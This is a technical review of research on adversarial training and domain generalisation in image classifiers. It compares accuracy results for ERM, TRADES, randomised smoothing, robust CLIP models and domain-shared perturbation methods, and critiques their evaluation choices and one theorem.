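The choice of validation data can matter more than the training method. Suppose one set of hyperparameters scores 95% on the training domains and 78% on the target, and another scores 94% and 82%. Training-domain validation would lead to the first set and a reported accuracy of 78%, while target-domain validation would lead to the second and 82%. A paper that used training-domain validation for ERM and target-domain validation for its own method could therefore report a four-point gain even if the two methods were identical. Target-domain validation also uses information that nobody has when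 the domain is really unseen.

Tuning the perturbation radius on clean validation images from the training domains selects a radius of zero whenever adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on those domains. This rules out a radius that would improve accuracy only on the target domain.

ERM is hard to beat under these rules. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that no domain generalisation method had significantly outperformed a well-tuned ERM model with a modern network and good data augmentation. Papers on newer methods report gains. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points over recent baselines on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, using a pre-trained network with fixed weights.

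### AT with a radius of 2/255

Alhamoud and colleagues ran their comparison of ERM, the mixed loss and TRADES not only on PACS but on all four DomainBed datasets. They started from a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pre-training and chose settings by training-domain validation. The mixed loss used five PGD steps, and TRADES used $\beta=3$. Clean accuracy on the target domain, averaged over four runs, was as follows:

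| Dataset | ERM | Mixed loss with PGD | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.24% | 75.29% | 72.32% |
| OfficeHome | 58.88% | 52.19% | 48.47% |
| VLCS | 74.55% | 69.15% | 69.36% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.10% | 27.53% | 25.27% |
| Average | 64.4% | 56.0% | 53.9% |

ERM was more accurate in every comparison, by about five to nearly nineteen points. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the smallest gap between ERM and the mixed loss, on PACS, is more than five times its standard error. Much of the accuracy loss under AT also appeared on the training domains, so worse adaptation to new domains does not fully explain it.

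Doubling the radius to 4/255 lowered the mixed-loss models' accuracy by a further 1.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the dataset. With TRADES, accuracy on PACS fell to 50.96%, but this may reflect a failed training run more than a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because accuracy on the training domains also fell, from 91.16% to 66.71%.

The result surprised Alhamoud and colleagues because earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and shape should change less than texture between a photograph and a sketch. If AT did shift the models towards shape here, the benefit was too small to offset the losses.

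### How much robustness reaches the new domain

Robustness to attack did carry over to unseen domains, but to very different degrees. The table gives the mixed-loss models' accuracy under AutoAttack and the share of their correct answers on clean images that remained correct under attack, calculated as attacked accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Attacked accuracy, training domains | Attacked accuracy, target | Share surviving, training domains | Share surviving, target |
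|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.00% | 56.69% | 82% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | 52.32% | 34.03% | 73% | 65% |
| VLCS | 58.76% | 47.12% | 74% | 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.85% | 3.96% | 74% | 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 83.33% | 61.04% | 87% | 67% |

On PACS, accuracy under attack was 19 points lower on the target domain than on the training domains. It would have been about 14 points lower even if 82% of correct answers had still stayed correct under attack, as on the training domains, because the model classifies fewer clean images correctly in a new style. Most of the drop on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS therefore comes from errors the model makes without any attack.

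On TerraIncognita, by contrast, the attack overturned six in seven of the model's few correct answers at a new camera location. Those answers were probably correct by a narrow margin, so a small perturbation was enough to change them. A developer who measured robustness only at the training locations would have expected about 53% accuracy under attack, but accuracy at the new location was 4%.

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that greater robustness on the training domains means greater robustness on the target. The results at 2/255 are consistent with this, since TRADES was more robust than the mixed loss on both the training domains and the target for every DomainBed dataset. At 4/255, OfficeHome is the one exception. TRADES was less robust there on the training domains and slightly more robust on the target, but the differences are within the noise. With only two methods compared per dataset,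 these results are weak evidence of a general rule.

The Camelyon17 test is the most encouraging. The networks trained on images from four hospitals and were tested on a fifth, where clean accuracy was 93.56% for ERM, 91.41% for the mixed loss and 90.49% for TRADES. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that AT reduces accuracy less here because images from different hospitals differ in ways that resemble pixel perturbations. The mixed loss's two-point drop could be chance, since accuracy varied by about two points between runs. If the drop is real, though, errors rose by a third, from 6.4% to 8.6%, and a hospital with no reason to fear attacks would gain nothing from AT.

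### Certificates in a new domain

AutoAttack can only fail to find a harmful perturbation, so Alhamoud and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, which can prove that none exists. Instead of classifying an image once, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ under the noise, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

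$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.9$, the certified radius is 0.32. The experiments estimated $p_A$ from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

The formula holds for images from any domain, but the guarantee can be less useful on a new domain because the model's answer may be wrong or less stable under noise. On PACS, the average certified radius of a ResNet-50 was only about 6% smaller on the unseen domain. On Camelyon17, certified accuracy fell about four times as much as on PACS, even though clean accuracy held up well.

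These models trained on random noise, so the result applies to noise training and not to adversarial training. It shows that tolerance to noise carries over to new styles. On PACS images from the target domain with added noise of standard deviation 0.5, a model trained without noise reached 21.17% accuracy, and one trained with noise reached 68.70%.

Visual similarity did not predict how well the certificates transferred to unseen domains. Photographs were the PACS domain least like the other three, by a standard measure of the distance between sets of images. Yet when photographs were the target, the average certified radius was larger on them than on the training domains. A likely reason is that the network was pre-trained on over a million ImageNet photographs, so photographs were not a truly unseen domain.

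### A second study finds no difference

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested plain AT before proposing methods that share perturbations across a whole domain. They used a ResNet-18 and a one-step attack with a radius of 0.1. In a first comparison with the same fixed settings throughout, ERM averaged 71.1% accuracy over PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and NICO, and AT averaged 71.2%. AT raised accuracy on PACS from 79.7% to 81.5% but lowered it on NICO from 70.7% to 68.2%.

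They then searched over settings for each method, with eight random trials per dataset, or six for NICO and Colored MNIST (the red and green digits that Ye and colleagues also used). The results are averages of three runs, with standard errors:

| Dataset | ERM | AT | How they chose settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7 ± 0.3% | 82.6 ± 0.4% | training domains |
| OfficeHome | 62.1 ± 0.1% | 62.1 ± 0.3% | training domains |
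| VLCS | 74.4 ± 1.0% | 76.2 ± 0.3% | training domains |
| NICO | 73.2 ± 1.9% | 69.7 ± 1.6% | a further domain |
| Colored MNIST | 28.1 ± 1.5% | 29.1 ± 1.5% | target domain |

Averaging the rows gives 63.9% for both methods, although the paper's table lists 64.3% for AT. Each individual difference is less than twice its standard error. Ye and colleagues had earlier run ERM on four of these datasets with the same type of network, and their accuracies differ from the ERM results here by up to 1.8 points, as much as the largest gain from AT. A small benefit from AT on PACS and VLCS is plausible, but this experiment can't establish it.

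On Colored MNIST, both methods scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, because the colour that indicated one class in training mostly indicates the other at test time. Wang and colleagues used target-domain validation for this dataset because the methods hardly differed under training-domain validation. Even with target-domain validation, AT did not stop the model from relying on colour.

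The drop on NICO also fits the idea that AT doesn't address spurious features. Wang and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of a picture influenced each prediction. In their examples, both ERM and AT models used the background, but a few selected pictures are weak evidence.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies share three datasets, PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS. On these, the mixed loss changed accuracy by −5.0, −6.7 and −5.4 points respectively in Alhamoud and colleagues' experiments, while AT changed it by +0.9, 0.0 and +1.8 points in Wang and colleagues' search. Both studies chose settings by training-domain validation on these datasets, so the selection rule is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

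The radius is a better candidate. Wang and colleagues don't state which norm they used for plain AT, but they limit their shared perturbations in the $\ell_2$ norm. If they did the same here, the two radii are very far apart. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 2/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of

$$\frac{2}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx3.0,$$

which is thirty times 0.1. (If the 0.1 were an $\ell_\infty$ radius, it would be nearly thirteen times as large as 2/255, and such mild effects would be hard to explain.) On corrupted images, Kireev and colleagues had also found that AT helps most at small radii. Wang and colleagues' own tests on NICO point the same way, since accuracy fell sharply as they enlarged the perturbation.

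A one-step attack also finds weaker perturbations than five steps of PGD, which makes the training even milder. The mixed loss has the opposite effect on the comparison because it keeps half the weight on clean images, yet it reduced accuracy more.

The networks differ too, but the larger one did not score higher. Alhamoud and colleagues' ERM models reached 80.24% on PACS and 58.88% on OfficeHome with a ResNet-50, whereas Wang and colleagues' reached 81.7% and 62.1% with a ResNet-18. This suggests that Alhamoud and colleagues tuned their ERM baseline less, so the baseline that beat AT was, if anything, too weak.

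Neither study tested AT over a range of radii that includes both values while keeping everything else fixed, so this explanation remains a conjecture. If it is right, AT lowers accuracy by several points at a radius large enough to resist attacks and makes little difference at a much smaller one. Even the best gain, 1.8 points on VLCS, is small compared with the drop in accuracy from the training domains to the target. For Alhamoud and colleagues' ERM models, that drop was 10 points on VLCS, 14 on PACS, 18 on OfficeHome and 43 on TerraIncognita.

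### When the target can be used for fine-tuning

These results seem to contradict an established finding, but the experiments behind that finding continued to train the network on labelled data from the new task, as Alhamoud and colleagues point out. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks with adversarial pre-training on ImageNet reached higher accuracy on later tasks than networks with ordinary pre-training. Utrera and colleagues confirmed the advantage in 2021 and attributed it to a greater reliance on shape.

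The difference is easiest to see if we split a network into a feature extractor $\phi$ and a final classifier $w$. Fine-tuning can choose a new classifier for the target domain $T$, whereas domain generalisation has to keep the classifier $w_S$ from the training domains. For any extractor,

$$\min_w R_T(w\circ\phi)\ \le\ R_T(w_S\circ\phi),$$

and the gap between the two sides can be large. Suppose that an extractor turns each picture into a single number. For photographs, cats get 0 and dogs get 2, so the classifier learns to say "dog" above 1. For sketches, cats get 3 and dogs get 5. The old classifier then calls every sketch a dog and errs on all the cats, but a few labelled sketches are enough to move the threshold to 4 and remove every error. A second extractor might leave the old threshold in a reasonable place but mix some cats with dogs, so that a fifth of sketches are misclassified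 wherever the threshold goes. The first extractor is better for fine-tuning and the second is better without it.

Adversarial pre-training may well produce features of the first kind. Success after fine-tuning shows that the left side of the inequality is low, but the right side applies to a user with no target data.

Unlabelled target data may not be enough either. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) added AT or TRADES to methods that learn from labelled training domains and unlabelled target images. Both made the models more robust but greatly reduced their clean accuracy on the target. The paper's own method, which keeps adaptation and AT from interfering with each other, reduced this drop to less than one point, but the non-robust models still had the highest clean accuracy.

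The pre-training experiment of Yi and colleagues is a case in between. Their ResNet-34 had labelled data for the task, in the form of enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but none with the corruptions that it met in the test. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10-C:

| Fine-tuning | No pre-training | Ordinary pre-training | AT pre-training, $\ell_2$ | AT pre-training, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
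| ERM | 68.59% | 69.69% | 70.63% | 70.68% |
| AT, $\ell_2$ | 71.89% | 71.87% | 73.69% | 73.89% |

Compared with ordinary pre-training, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy by about one point when followed by ERM and about two when followed by AT. The gains are consistent but small, and the results have no error bars. Enlarging the images had a much greater effect. Without pre-training, ERM scored 57.75% on images of the original size and 68.59% on the enlarged ones.

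This is some evidence that robust features can help on shifted data the model has not seen, but it covers only noise, blur and similar corruptions of familiar pictures, where AT already has its best record. A study could settle the matter by pre-training a model adversarially, training it with ERM on several domains, and testing it on a domain with a different style. Neither Alhamoud and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did this, since both applied AT after pre-training.

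### Vision-language models on unseen datasets

Recent work has moved to models trained on pictures and captions, above all CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million image–text pairs. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to produce similar lists of numbers for matching pairs. To classify a picture, one encodes a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the sentence most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the task. It makes CLIP easy to test on many datasets, but "unseen" has a weaker meaning here. CLIP's original training data may have included similar pictures from the web, so a dataset is only certain to be unseen in the later adversarial training.

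Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, compared several ways of adding robustness to a small CLIP model. Most fine-tune the image encoder on perturbed ImageNet pictures with a radius of 1/255. TeCoA trains it to name the right class, while FARE uses no labels and keeps the encoding of a perturbed picture close to that of the clean one. Their own method, AdvFLYP, instead uses a million captioned pictures from the web and CLIP's original matching task. All the models then classified pictures from fourteen other datasets:

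| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP with regularisation | 55.84% | 37.74% |

No robust model matched the original CLIP's accuracy on clean images. The model trained on varied web pictures lost 6.2 points, compared with 10.7 for TeCoA, and was also more robust. TGA-ZSR, which guides the model's attention with text, kept 37.93% accuracy under PGD but almost none under AutoAttack, which shows that weak tests can overstate robustness. The original CLIP also had the highest clean accuracy in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), which fine-tuned on a captioning dataset, and the robust models in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) lost some clean accuracy over thirteen datasets.

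These comparisons lack a control model fine-tuned on clean images. Xing and colleagues note that even clean fine-tuning on ImageNet can make CLIP less accurate on other data, so perturbations may not explain all of the loss. One of their results suggests this happened. The PMG-AFT method raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.75% to 61.74% but lowered average clean accuracy on four ImageNet variants with different kinds of images from 41.89% to 32.66%.

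*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two causes. It compares two versions of a larger CLIP model, both fine-tuned on ImageNet with TeCoA, one with a perturbation radius of 2/255 and the other with 4/255. The larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9% on ImageNet and from 47.6% to 39.6% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. It also lowered accuracy on every other dataset variant tested. So the perturbations themselves reduce accuracy on unfamiliar pictures.

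Their main experiment avoided fine-tuning. They trained an image encoder adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web pictures, with a radius of 4/255 that rose to 8/255 in the last stage. They claim that the resulting model, ΔCLIP, is robust at little or no cost in clean accuracy. It did beat OpenAI's best CLIP model on several datasets, but that model was smaller and had learned from fewer pictures. A fairer comparison is CLIPA-H/14, from *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), which has the same size of image encoder and used the same collection without AT:

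| Test pictures | CLIPA-H/14, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 94.3% | 91.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 72.7% | 68.3% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 74.1% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fooled earlier networks) | 76.9% | 46.1% | 21.6% |

ΔCLIP did worse than CLIPA on all five. The comparison isn't exact, because CLIPA saw more than twice as many training samples, mostly at a lower resolution, and ΔCLIP also trained on machine-written captions. The two were about equal at finding the picture that matches a caption and the caption that matches a picture. Still, a thirty-point gap on ImageNet-A is hard to reconcile with robustness that doesn't reduce accuracy.

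The losses were smallest for renditions and sketches and much larger for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and PMG-AFT's losses show the same pattern. This may be because AT teaches a network to use outlines, which survive a change of drawing style, and to neglect the finer detail that helps with awkward photographs. If so, AT may do the least harm when the style changes, even though that looks like the larger shift.

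Scale and variety did not make models robust in every domain either. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that ΔCLIP classified 91.7% of car pictures correctly, and 88.0% under attack. On satellite images, which are rarer on the web, its accuracy was 37.8%, and 5.0% under attack. OpenAI's non-robust models scored over 61% on the clean satellite images.

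## Perturbations shared across a domain

In plain AT, the adversary chooses a separate perturbation for every image, whereas a shift from photographs to sketches, or from grass to snow, changes all the images in a domain in much the same way. Wang and colleagues found no average gain from plain AT on PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and NICO, and they attribute this to the mismatch. They argue that an adversary that perturbs each image separately can't distinguish the object from its background, so it may damage either. Because backgrounds and styles recur across the images of a domain, and surfaces such as grass repeat within a single image, they restricted the adversary to perturbations with the same kinds of regularity.

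### One perturbation per domain

A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that an attacker adds to every image. Wang and colleagues' version of universal AT learns one such pattern $\delta_e$ for each training domain $e$, whose distribution is $P^e$:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e\ \max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^e}\big[L(\theta;x+\delta_e,y)\big].$$

In plain AT the maximum is inside the average, so the adversary chooses a separate worst-case perturbation for each image. Here the maximum is outside the average, so the adversary chooses one perturbation to maximise the average loss over the whole domain. The adversary can therefore reach only those distributions in the $W_\infty$ ball obtained by moving every image by the same amount in the same direction. Brightening every image equally is one such shift.

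An adversary that must apply the same perturbation to every image is weaker at the same radius. The earlier model misclassifies 4 of 100 images and has another 11 within $r$ of its decision boundary. If the boundary is straight, with six of the 11 on one side and five on the other, a shared perturbation can move at most six across it. The worst-case error is then at most 10%, compared with 15% for separate perturbations.

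An experiment by Wang and colleagues motivated the approach. They trained networks on NICO with perturbations of increasing $\ell_2$ length. Accuracy in unseen contexts fell steeply under plain AT, but not when all images in a domain shared one perturbation. They concluded that shared perturbations prepare a model for large shifts. A simpler explanation is that shared perturbations do less damage than separate ones of the same length, so training can tolerate longer ones.

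The tolerance also has limits. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested one perturbation per domain on the same dataset in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Accuracy was 68.9% to 72.6% for radii from 0.01 to 0.1, depending on the adversary's step size, and 64.6% to 67.9% for radii from 1 to 10.

There is also a problem with the diagnosis itself. Grass is in a different place in each photograph, so no fixed pattern of pixel changes turns all of it into snow. And the perturbations in the main experiments were tiny. Outside Colored MNIST, Wang and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, which on a 224 × 224 colour image is a root-mean-square change of

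$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\times255\approx0.07$$

brightness levels per value. Brightening an image by 0.2 of the pixel range has an $\ell_2$ length of about 78. Any benefit from such small perturbations can't come from showing the model new backgrounds.

### Two ways to structure the perturbation

Wang and colleagues proposed two refinements. The first, MAT, gives each domain $k$ learned perturbations and adds a mixture of them to every image:

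$$\delta_e=\sum_{i=1}^k\alpha_i\delta_i,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon,\quad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

They searched over values of $k$ from 5 to 20. Training starts from random perturbations and weights, then visits each domain in turn:

1. Draw a batch of images from the domain and add the current mixture to all of them.
2. Take one gradient step on each $\delta_i$ and each $\alpha_i$ to raise the batch's average loss.
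3. Shrink any $\delta_i$ longer than $\varepsilon$ back to length $\varepsilon$.
4. Add the new mixture to the same images and update the network by gradient descent.

The perturbations carry over from one batch to the next, so they develop over the whole of training.

The objective is the same for every $k$, including $k=1$, because a weighted average of perturbations no longer than $\varepsilon$ is itself no longer than $\varepsilon$, and a single perturbation can already be any vector within that limit. Mixing changes only the search for the perturbation. With equal weights, each gradient step on the $\delta_i$ moves the mixture $1/k$ as far as it would move a single perturbation, so a large $k$ acts much like a small step size.

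The other method, LDAT, uses one perturbation per domain and does restrict its pattern. For each colour channel of an $N\times N$ image, the perturbation is a matrix product

$$\delta_e=AB,\qquad A\in\mathbb{R}^{N\times l},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{l\times N},$$

so its rank is at most $l$. With $l=1$, the change at each pixel is a number for its row times a number for its column, which can produce stripes or a smooth gradient but not a diagonal line. For $N=224$ and $l=10$, each channel needs 4,480 numbers instead of 50,176. Training follows the same steps as MAT, except that the adversary updates $A$ and $B$.

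### A lower bound on reliance

Wang and colleagues support both methods with a theorem about a linear classifier that has one core feature and one spurious feature. The core feature $x_c$ equals the label $y=\pm1$. The spurious feature $x_s$ equals $\beta y$ with probability $p$ and $-\beta y$ otherwise, so $p=0.5$ means no correlation and $p$ near 1 a strong one. The classifier $w_cx_c+w_sx_s$ starts at zero and learns by gradient descent for a limited time $t$. Its reliance on the spurious feature is the ratio

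$$\omega(t)=\frac{w_s(t)\,\beta}{|w_c(t)\,x_c|}.$$

For ERM, an earlier theorem by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur bounds this ratio from below, up to a constant factor, by

$$\frac{1}{M\ln(t+1)}\,\ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $M$ is the largest margin of the best separating classifier and $c$ is a positive constant. The bound rises with $p$. When every input also receives a shared perturbation $\delta$, Wang and colleagues obtain the lower bound

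$$\frac{1}{M\ln(t+1)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\beta+\delta y}\ln\frac{c_1+p}{c_2+p^{1/2-s}(1-p)^{1/2+s}}\right],\qquad s=\frac{\delta y}{2\beta},$$

with positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. They show that it doesn't rise steadily with $p$ if $2sc_1+c_2+\tfrac34+\tfrac32s<0$, and infer that the model will rely less on the spurious feature.

That inference is wrong. A lower bound only says how small the reliance cannot be. If one model's reliance is at least 0.1 and another's at least 0.2, the first could still be 0.9 and the second 0.25. An upper bound would be needed, and the proof contains one for the spurious weight:

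$$w_s\beta<\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{\beta+\delta y}{\beta-\delta y}.$$

The perturbation adds a term that doesn't depend on $p$. The first term, which is present even without a perturbation, rises from 1.10 at $p=0.9$ to 2.30 at $p=0.99$ and grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1.

The condition is also nearly impossible to meet. It fails whenever $s$ is zero or positive, and the theorem describes $s$ as close to zero. Given the constants, it can hold only if the perturbation is more than about 80% as large as the spurious feature. Even then it holds for just one of the two classes, because $s$ changes sign with the label.

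### Accuracy of MAT and LDAT

The experiments used the same networks and selection rules as the comparison of ERM with plain AT:

| Dataset | ERM | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7 ± 0.3% | 82.3 ± 0.5% | 82.6 ± 0.5% |
| OfficeHome | 62.1 ± 0.1% | 64.5 ± 2.1% | 61.0 ± 0.9% |
| VLCS | 74.4 ± 1.0% | 74.6 ± 0.8% | 75.3 ± 0.3% |
| NICO | 73.2 ± 1.9% | 74.2 ± 1.5% | 74.4 ± 1.6% |
| Average of these four | 72.9% | 73.9% | 73.3% |
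| Colored MNIST | 28.1 ± 1.5% | 65.4 ± 8.1% | 52.5 ± 5.4% |

On the four photographic and artistic datasets, MAT scored one point higher than ERM, and LDAT about half a point higher. More than half of MAT's gain comes from OfficeHome, where its standard error is 2.1 points. The paper reports gains of up to 1.4 points without Colored MNIST, but that average also leaves out VLCS, because the headings of two averages are swapped in its table. Plain AT averaged 72.7% and did better than MAT on PACS and VLCS.

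The small gains also depend on the settings. In a separate test that varied only the rank $l$, LDAT's accuracy on NICO ranged from 66.2% to 70.0% across six values, and only the best result beat ERM's 69.7%.

Averaged over all five datasets, accuracy is 72.2% for MAT and 63.9% for ERM, but nearly all of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. This dataset has three domains, in which colour agrees with the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of digits. Random label errors limit a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested on a single domain, evidently the reversed one, and chose settings using data from that same domain. They also tuned the radius for MAT and LDAT between 0.1 and 100 but fixed the step for plain AT at 0.1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing perturbations.

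Colored MNIST also fits the explanation behind the methods poorly. Each of its domains contains both red and green digits, so colour is not shared across a domain the way a drawing style is.

Wang and colleagues cite the fall in accuracy at large $k$ and $l$ as evidence for simple perturbations. On Colored MNIST, LDAT scored 24.9% at $l=200$, 19.0% at $l=500$ and 10.3% at $l=1000$. But the digits are 28 pixels wide, so no perturbation can have a rank above 28, and all three settings allow the same perturbations. The decline must come from how the search for perturbations behaves or from chance.

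MAT's results from training on a single PACS style are hard to believe. It averaged about 81% accuracy on the other three styles, almost as high as when it trained on three styles. A network trained only on sketches recognised 93.3% of photographs. In the same kind of test, Xin and colleagues' closely related method averaged 59.9%, and their sketch-trained network recognised 56.4% of photographs. Wang and colleagues may have trained their networks on more than one style by mistake.

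### The link to invariant risk minimisation

Xin and colleagues arrived at shared perturbations from a different direction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every training domain. The practical version adds a penalty to each domain's risk. If $f$ is the model's output before conversion to a probability, the penalty is

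$$\Big(\frac{d}{dw}\,R_{P^e}(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2,$$

which is zero when scaling the output up or down would not help in that domain. Suppose that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another. A classifier that uses only colour should give its answer a probability of 0.9 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second. No single scale does both, so the penalty is positive. If shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, a classifier based on shape can have a penalty of zero.

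For small perturbations, plain AT and domain-wise AT also amount to ERM with a penalty:

$$\text{plain AT: } \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{P^e}\|\nabla_xL\|,\qquad \text{domain-wise AT: } \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{P^e}\nabla_xL\big\|.$$

The domain-wise version averages gradients over each domain, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. Xin and colleagues show that, apart from terms due to the network's biases, the IRM penalty is the square of a reweighted version of this average, with the images themselves as the weights. In the extreme case where every domain contains one image and the perturbation is a small multiple of that image, the penalties from IRM and domain-wise adversarial training match up to a constant factor and the bias terms.

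This is a looser connection than it sounds, because the reweighting can change the answer completely. For a linear classifier $w\cdot x+b$ with the logistic loss, the domain-wise penalty works out as

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|\;\big|P^e(y=1)-\mathbb{E}_{P^e}[\hat p(x)]\big|,$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted probability that $y=1$. It only checks that the model predicts each class at the right average rate. Take again equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of each on their usual background. A classifier that looks only at the background and predicts "cow" with probability 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand has a penalty of zero. The IRM penalty would expose it as soon as a second domain had a different correlation. In deep networks the gradient's direction varies from image to image, so domain-wise AT may detect more than this, but the algebra doesn't show that it does.

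### Results for domain-wise AT

Xin and colleagues' method, DAT, is universal AT with one perturbation per domain, the $k=1$ case of MAT. They tested it on two datasets dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST and NICO) and two dominated by diversity shift (PACS and TerraIncognita):

| Training | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
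| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| Plain AT | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| One perturbation for all domains | 58.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| DAT | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

DAT outperformed ERM on every dataset, which none of the other adversarial methods did, including those of Sinha and colleagues and Volpi and colleagues. But outside Colored MNIST the gains were only 0.1 to 0.5 points, and only the 0.5-point gain on PACS exceeds the reported error bars. The large gain on Colored MNIST, here averaged over all three domains as targets, again depends on using target data to choose settings. With training-domain validation, DAT scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%.

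The per-domain results show that DAT did not remove the reliance on colour. Its accuracy on the reversed domain was 47.5%, higher than ERM's 30.0% but still below chance. On the other two domains it reached 78.5% and 79.3%, above the 75% maximum for a classifier that ignores colour.

On PACS, DAT did better than Xin and colleagues' own ERM runs on cartoons (77.6% against 74.2%) and sketches (77.6% against 72.9%), but worse on photographs (92.6% against 94.7%).

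Xin and colleagues also tested directly whether DAT reduces reliance on backgrounds. They trained on pictures whose backgrounds came from other images of the same class, then tested on pictures with backgrounds from random classes. DAT scored 72.6% and ERM 71.9%. With 4,185 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a larger comparison on six DomainBed datasets, DAT averaged 71.2% and ERM 70.9%. CORAL, an older method that aligns feature statistics across domains, averaged 71.8%.

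These results are not an independent replication of MAT and LDAT, because the two papers share two authors. In both, shared perturbations gain a point or less on realistic images, and much more on Colored MNIST when the settings are chosen using the target domain.

### Learned transformations in place of pixel patterns

What the images of a domain share is often a rule, such as "draw it in pencil", that changes different pixels in each image. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, learn such rules from the training domains. They assume that a function $G(x,e)$ turns an underlying image $x$ into its version in domain $e$ without affecting the label, and they require the model's predictions to stay nearly the same:

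$$\min_\theta R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(G(x,e))\big)\big]\le\gamma\ \text{ for every domain } e,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities and $\gamma$ is a small margin. In practice, the method has four steps:

1. Train an image-to-image network on the training domains, so that it separates an image's content from its style and can redraw the content in another style.
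2. Redraw each training image with a random style code.
3. Update the classifier to lower its usual loss plus $\lambda$ times the distance between its predictions for the original and redrawn images.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if that distance exceeds $\gamma$, and lower it otherwise.

Unlike AT, this method doesn't search for the most harmful style. The classifier meets random ones, and the rising weight $\lambda$ enforces consistency.

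| Dataset | ERM | Model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 36.7% | 68.5% |
| PACS | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 73.3% | 94.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.3% | 52.3% |

Robey and colleagues chose settings without data from the target domain, which makes their Colored MNIST result much stronger evidence than those for MAT and DAT. Their model reached 63.5% on the reversed domain, whereas DAT had reached 10.2% when its settings were chosen without target data. Their model does better because the network redraws a red 5 as a green 5, and the classifier has to give both the same label. Adding the redrawn images to ERM's training data gave an average of only 48.3%, and keeping $\lambda$ fixed gave 58.1%, so enforcing consistency also matters.

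The dataset suits the method unusually well because both colours occur in training, so the network can learn to swap them. The network can't be expected to learn a style that no training domain resembles. On PACS, almost all of the improvement came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 85.2%, while accuracy on art fell from 83.2% to 80.6%.

The 21-point gain on Camelyon17 is partly due to a weak and unstable baseline, which has an error bar of 9.9 points. Alhamoud and colleagues' ERM model did almost as well as the model-based method at an unseen hospital, though with a different split of the hospitals. In Robey and colleagues' tests, ordinary changes of brightness, contrast and colour also worked well in place of the learned transformations.

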